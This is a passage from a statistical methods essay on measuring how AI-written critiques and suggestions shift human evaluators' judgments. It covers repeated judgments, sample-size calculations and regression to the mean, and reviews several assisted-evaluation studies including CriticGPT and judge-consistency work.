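In the second row, help strengthens a preference the evaluator already had. Answers change less often than they would without help (26% versus 32%), and the excess is only 0.01. In the third row, help reverses the preference, and the excess is 0.36.

The last row shows why the study needs aided repeats. This evaluator has no preference and, when helped, always chooses the output that the critique favors. Their answer changes on half of the pairs whether or not the second judgment is aided, so a researcher who compared only those two rates would conclude that the critique had no effect. The difference between the rates is (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero whenever p is 0.5, regardless of how much the help changes the evaluator's choices.

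The excess measures how far the choice probability moved, but not whether the favored output changed. A move from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 16 points without changing the favored output, while a move from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 4 points but does change it.

Memory hides part of a shift if it affects every sequence equally, but it can create a false shift if a critique makes a pair easier to remember. Suppose help has no effect and p is 0.8 throughout, but evaluators who see the same critique twice recall half of their first answers. Two aided answers then differ 16% of the time instead of 32%. The excess disagreement between aided and unaided answers is 8 points, so researchers would infer a shift of 28 percentage points when there was none. They could check for this by testing whether the excess shrinks after a longer delay.

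Some items, such as a book that took 12 hours to read, are too memorable for evaluators to judge twice. Evaluators can instead judge each item once, with AI help on a random half of the items. This avoids the memory problem and lets researchers measure how far AI help moves the average judgment, but not how many individual judgments it changes.

### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose that 25% of answers change without help and 30% change with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

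$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30\times 0.70 + 0.25\times 0.75)}{(0.30-0.25)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

comparisons. Each comparison is a pair that one person judges twice, so the two groups together need about 5,000 judgments.

The formula treats every comparison as independent, but some people change their answers more than others. If each evaluator makes m comparisons and the correlation between two comparisons from the same person is ρ, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45 and each group needs about 4,300 comparisons. With 10 per person, the factor is 1.45 and each group needs about 1,800, so it is better to recruit more evaluators than to ask each one for more comparisons.

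This penalty applies in full when each person works in only one condition. If everyone does some pairs with help and some without, differences in how consistent they are in general cancel out, but differences in how they respond to help remain. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI system suggested for a task with objective answers. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A study that recruited people skeptical of AI would find a smaller effect of help than one that recruited enthusiasts.

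Existing tools for planning evaluations may overlook that one rater's answers to different items can be related. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) simulated comparisons between two models to find out how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more answers per item. Collecting more answers per item was often the better use of the budget. But the simulator treats answers to different items as independent, even though the same person may have given many of them. Pandita and Homan plan to model individual raters next.

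Detecting a small excess takes far more data than detecting a small difference in flip rates, because the excess is the square of the shift. If help consistently moves evaluators toward one output, such as the one the assistant favors, a much smaller study can detect the effect by comparing how often the two groups choose that output.

| Shift caused by help | Excess | Repeats needed in each of the three sequences to detect the excess | Judgments needed in each of two groups to detect the direction |
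|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 point | about 22,000 | about 200 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 4 points | about 1,600 | about 60 |
| 0.8 to 0.2 | 36 points | about 20 | about 7 |

These figures use the same power and threshold as before and assume that AI help causes the same shift on every pair. The smallest figures are rough. If help moves people toward the first output on some pairs and away from it on others, the last column applies only if the researchers can predict the direction of the shift on each pair.

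### Testing the direction of the changes

Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 pairs of outputs without AI help and then again with it, and change 280 answers. Of these changes, 160 are toward the output the assistant favored and 120 are away from it. Another group judges 1,000 pairs twice without help and changes 250 answers.

The totals, 28% and 25%, are not significantly different (p-value about 0.13), but the direction of the changes gives a clearer result. If help had no effect, noise should split the 280 changes about 140 to 140, with a standard deviation of 8.4. A split of 160 to 120 is 2.4 standard deviations from even (p-value about 0.02).

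This test assumes that people without AI help would change their judgments toward the assistant's choice as often as away from it, which may not be true. People may read more carefully the second time, and if the assistant usually favors the better output, they would move toward its choice without any help. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues describe evaluators' inconsistency as directionally biased. The limits of the rating scale may explain part of that bias, but it is still a good reason to check which way the unaided group's judgments changed.

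If that group's 250 changes split 140 to 110 toward the assistant's favorite, evaluators made a net shift of 3 points without help, and help added only 1 point. Even if the unaided changes split evenly, the evidence that help had an effect is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests. Chance affects both groups, so the difference between a net shift of 4 points and one of 0 has a p-value of about 0.08.

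A few people can also produce the whole net shift toward the assistant's choices. For example, 20 evaluators might judge 50 pairs each, with two of them always adopting the assistant's choice. If those two had picked its favorite 60% of the time on their own, they would switch toward it on 40 of their 100 pairs and never away. Even if the other 18 switched toward it 120 times and away from it 120 times, the total would be 160 switches toward and 120 away. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a general effect by calculating each person's net change and testing whether it is positive across people.

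### The false shift from choosing pairs by the first answer

A researcher may want to save money by offering help only where the evaluator disagreed with the assistant, since those are the answers that help could correct. This creates a shift toward the assistant's answers even if the help is useless.

Suppose an evaluator picks the assistant's favored output with probability 0.8 on every pair. Out of 1,000 pairs, they go against the assistant on about 200. If they look at those 200 again with no help, they will pick its favorite on about 160, and it will look as if the assistant had persuaded them 80% of the time. They would also have switched away from its favorite on about 160 of the other 800 pairs if the researcher had shown them those again.

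Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any items selected using one noisy judgment, including pairs on which the evaluator was unsure or outputs they rated perfect. Researchers can still study such items if they give help on a random half, because the unaided half will show the same false shift. But they can no longer assume that unaided changes split evenly. They could also select items using one judgment, then collect a new unaided judgment as the starting point.

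### What studies of assisted evaluation measured

Four projects from 2021 to 2025 studied AI help, but none based its main result on the same person judging the same item twice.

#### Help without an unaided group

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarize novels. A model first summarized short sections, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At the higher levels, labelers chose between two summaries, with instructions to judge them only against the model's lower-level summaries instead of the book. This saved time, because reading a book and writing a summary took a labeler more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

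The help was part of the task, so there were no unaided judgments to compare with these. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 recent books and rated the models' summaries. They agreed on which summaries were better nearly 80% of the time, but both had read the book, so this doesn't show whether either would have chosen differently from the lower-level summaries alone.

Having labelers repeat their judgments with the same help would not have shown whether the help changed those judgments either. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance. A model that saw only the passage summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who checks the next summary against that one will accept the proposal today and again next month. The labeler's two answers would match perfectly, and only a comparison with someone who had read the chapter would show that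 the help had changed the judgment.

The same labelers could choose between two book summaries twice, first from the lower-level summaries and then after reading the book. The choices have to come in that order because labelers can't forget the book once they've read it. A second group would make both choices from the lower-level summaries, to show how many answers change even without reading the book.

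#### Different people with and without help

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI labelers look for flaws in summaries that answered a question about a text. Six labelers worked on each question, covering three kinds of summary (written by a model, by a person, or by a person trying to mislead), each with and without help. No one saw the same text twice. The help was a list of up to eight critiques from a model, any of which a labeler could adopt with a click.

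On model-written summaries, labelers found a flaw in 54% of cases without AI help and 78% with it. Their average rating fell from 5.6 out of 7 without help to 4.9 with it. Ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, because it affects both groups alike and so wouldn't separate their averages.

The averages don't show how many judgments changed. If the same person had looked once with help and once without, the two findings would have differed in at least 24% of cases and possibly in as many as 68%. Similarly, the average rating could have dropped by 0.7 points because every labeler took off that much, or because a quarter of them took off nearly 3. But the difference between groups does set a minimum for the excess disagreement beyond ordinary inconsistency, because the average of the squared shifts can't be smaller than the square of the average shift. An average shift of 24 percentage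 points means an excess of at least 5.8 percentage points.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had hidden in each one, which makes it possible to check whether labelers were just accepting whatever the model suggested. Labelers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, with standard errors of 5 points each, so the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. The writers judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones. Help therefore seems to have led labelers to flaws they would have missed, as the random-error explanation predicts, without making them much less discerning.

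AI help had a larger effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), but it is harder to say whether it corrected anything. In the pre-registered experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using 20 possible tags such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some workers had no help, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text labeled as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the interface. Five people tagged each of 200 quotes in each condition.

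| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' majority labels (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Each worker took part in only one condition, so the experiment has an unaided group but no repeated judgments from the same worker. Random inconsistency could not have doubled the overlap with GPT-4, but the majority vote does exaggerate the effect on individuals. The three-, four- and five-worker agreement rates imply that a single worker chose, on average, between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and between 65% and 78% with them. The average worker's overlap with GPT-4 therefore rose by between 11 and 48 points, while the majority's rose by more than 40.

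The suggestions also changed which topics seemed common. Majorities of workers applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes without help and to 19 with text suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions took no less time, reported more confidence in most conditions, and did no worse on test questions with clear answers, so a developer who checked only for carelessness would have missed the effect.

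Higher agreement is a poor sign of quality here. When five people see the same suggestion, their answers are no longer independent, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that measures of agreement then rise automatically. GPT-4's score rose too, because it was graded on labels it had helped produce.

#### The nearest thing to an unaided repeat

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out problems in AI-written code. The researchers also tested it on other kinds of ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, contractors who looked at the answer again with the critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

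Assisted-evaluation studies need a baseline like the 6%. The team had selected answers by a first rating, so some later ratings would be lower even without help, and that baseline accounts for this. But the 6% comes from a second person, so it reflects both one contractor's inconsistency and differences between contractors.

The two rates also describe different sets of answers. Contractors reviewed an answer with a critique only if CriticGPT had claimed to find a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down unaided, the unaided rate among flagged answers would be 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24%, and the critiques would have added nothing. If it flagged half, selection could explain at most 12 of the 24 points. Having contractors review a random half of the flagged answers without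 the critique would have shown how much the critiques added.

The aided contractors also judged whether the critique had found a serious problem, but people do not always report accurately what influenced them. Wu's participants often gave reasons for choices they had not made. A contractor who would have lowered the rating anyway might attribute the change to the critique.

McAleese and colleagues also compared critiques that contractors wrote with and without CriticGPT's help. Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred the ones written with help 60% of the time (95% range roughly 56–65%). This is good evidence that help improved the critiques, but it doesn't measure whether help changes which of two answers an evaluator would choose. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed more when they could check them against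 a known bug.

#### Choosing between two outputs

RLHF relies mostly on pairwise comparisons, where the two OpenAI teams found little effect from AI help. Before settling on the flaw-finding task, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques made one person's comparisons more accurate, taking the majority judgment of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques gave a significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed so much labeling.

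If a single evaluator matches the majority 80% of the time and AI help raises this to 85%, detecting the gain takes about 900 judgments in each group, plus five more for every pair to establish the majority. The method also counts it as a mistake when a critique helps an evaluator spot an error that most unaided people miss, because the evaluator then disagrees with the majority.

McAleese and colleagues avoided that problem by using competition programming tasks, where tests show which solution is correct. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly improve their accuracy. The team suspected the critic had too little computing power to find the bugs, because they had needed many attempts to get a correct solution. Critic models have improved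 since, so both results may be out of date.

In both cases, the critiques may still have changed individual choices, since accuracy stays the same if as many judgments become wrong as become right. Having evaluators judge the same pairs again, both with and without critiques, would reveal these changes, and the known correct answers would show which ones were improvements.

### Help that is itself inconsistent

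AI systems don't always give the same verdict twice either. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models as judges, three times each on the same items with the same settings. On a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbots' conversations or declares a tie, the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order.

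Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. On average, two of its runs therefore differed in between 26% and 39% of cases, depending on how often all three verdicts were different. Newer judges may be more consistent, as Qwen 3 was more consistent than Llama 3.1.

Developers can make a model's output nearly repeatable by turning off random sampling, but this doesn't make its verdicts more accurate. On the summary test, Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.2% of the time without sampling and 79.4% in an average run with it. The majority verdict of three runs matched slightly more often, at 80.6%. Repeatable verdicts can also depend on something irrelevant. When Wu tried the swapped-choice test on AI judges, they relied on superficial cues instead of keeping track of their own choices.

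When evaluators see an AI's verdict or critique, some of their inconsistency may come from the AI, because its help may favor a different output each time. Suppose the assistant favors output A in 80% of runs. An evaluator picks A 95% of the time when the assistant favors A and 45% of the time when it favors B, so they pick A 85% of the time overall. If they judge the pair twice and see new help each time, their two answers differ 25.5% of the time. If they see the same text both times, their answers differ 17.5% of the time. The 8-point difference comes from the assistant's inconsistency.

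To learn how one particular critique affects people, researchers should show the same text both times an evaluator judges an item. To learn how the assistant affects people in everyday use, they should generate new help each time and save it. In both cases, they should use the help the evaluator actually saw to decide whether a change was toward or away from the assistant. If they reran the assistant later, it might favor the other output, and they would count some changes toward the assistant as changes away from it.
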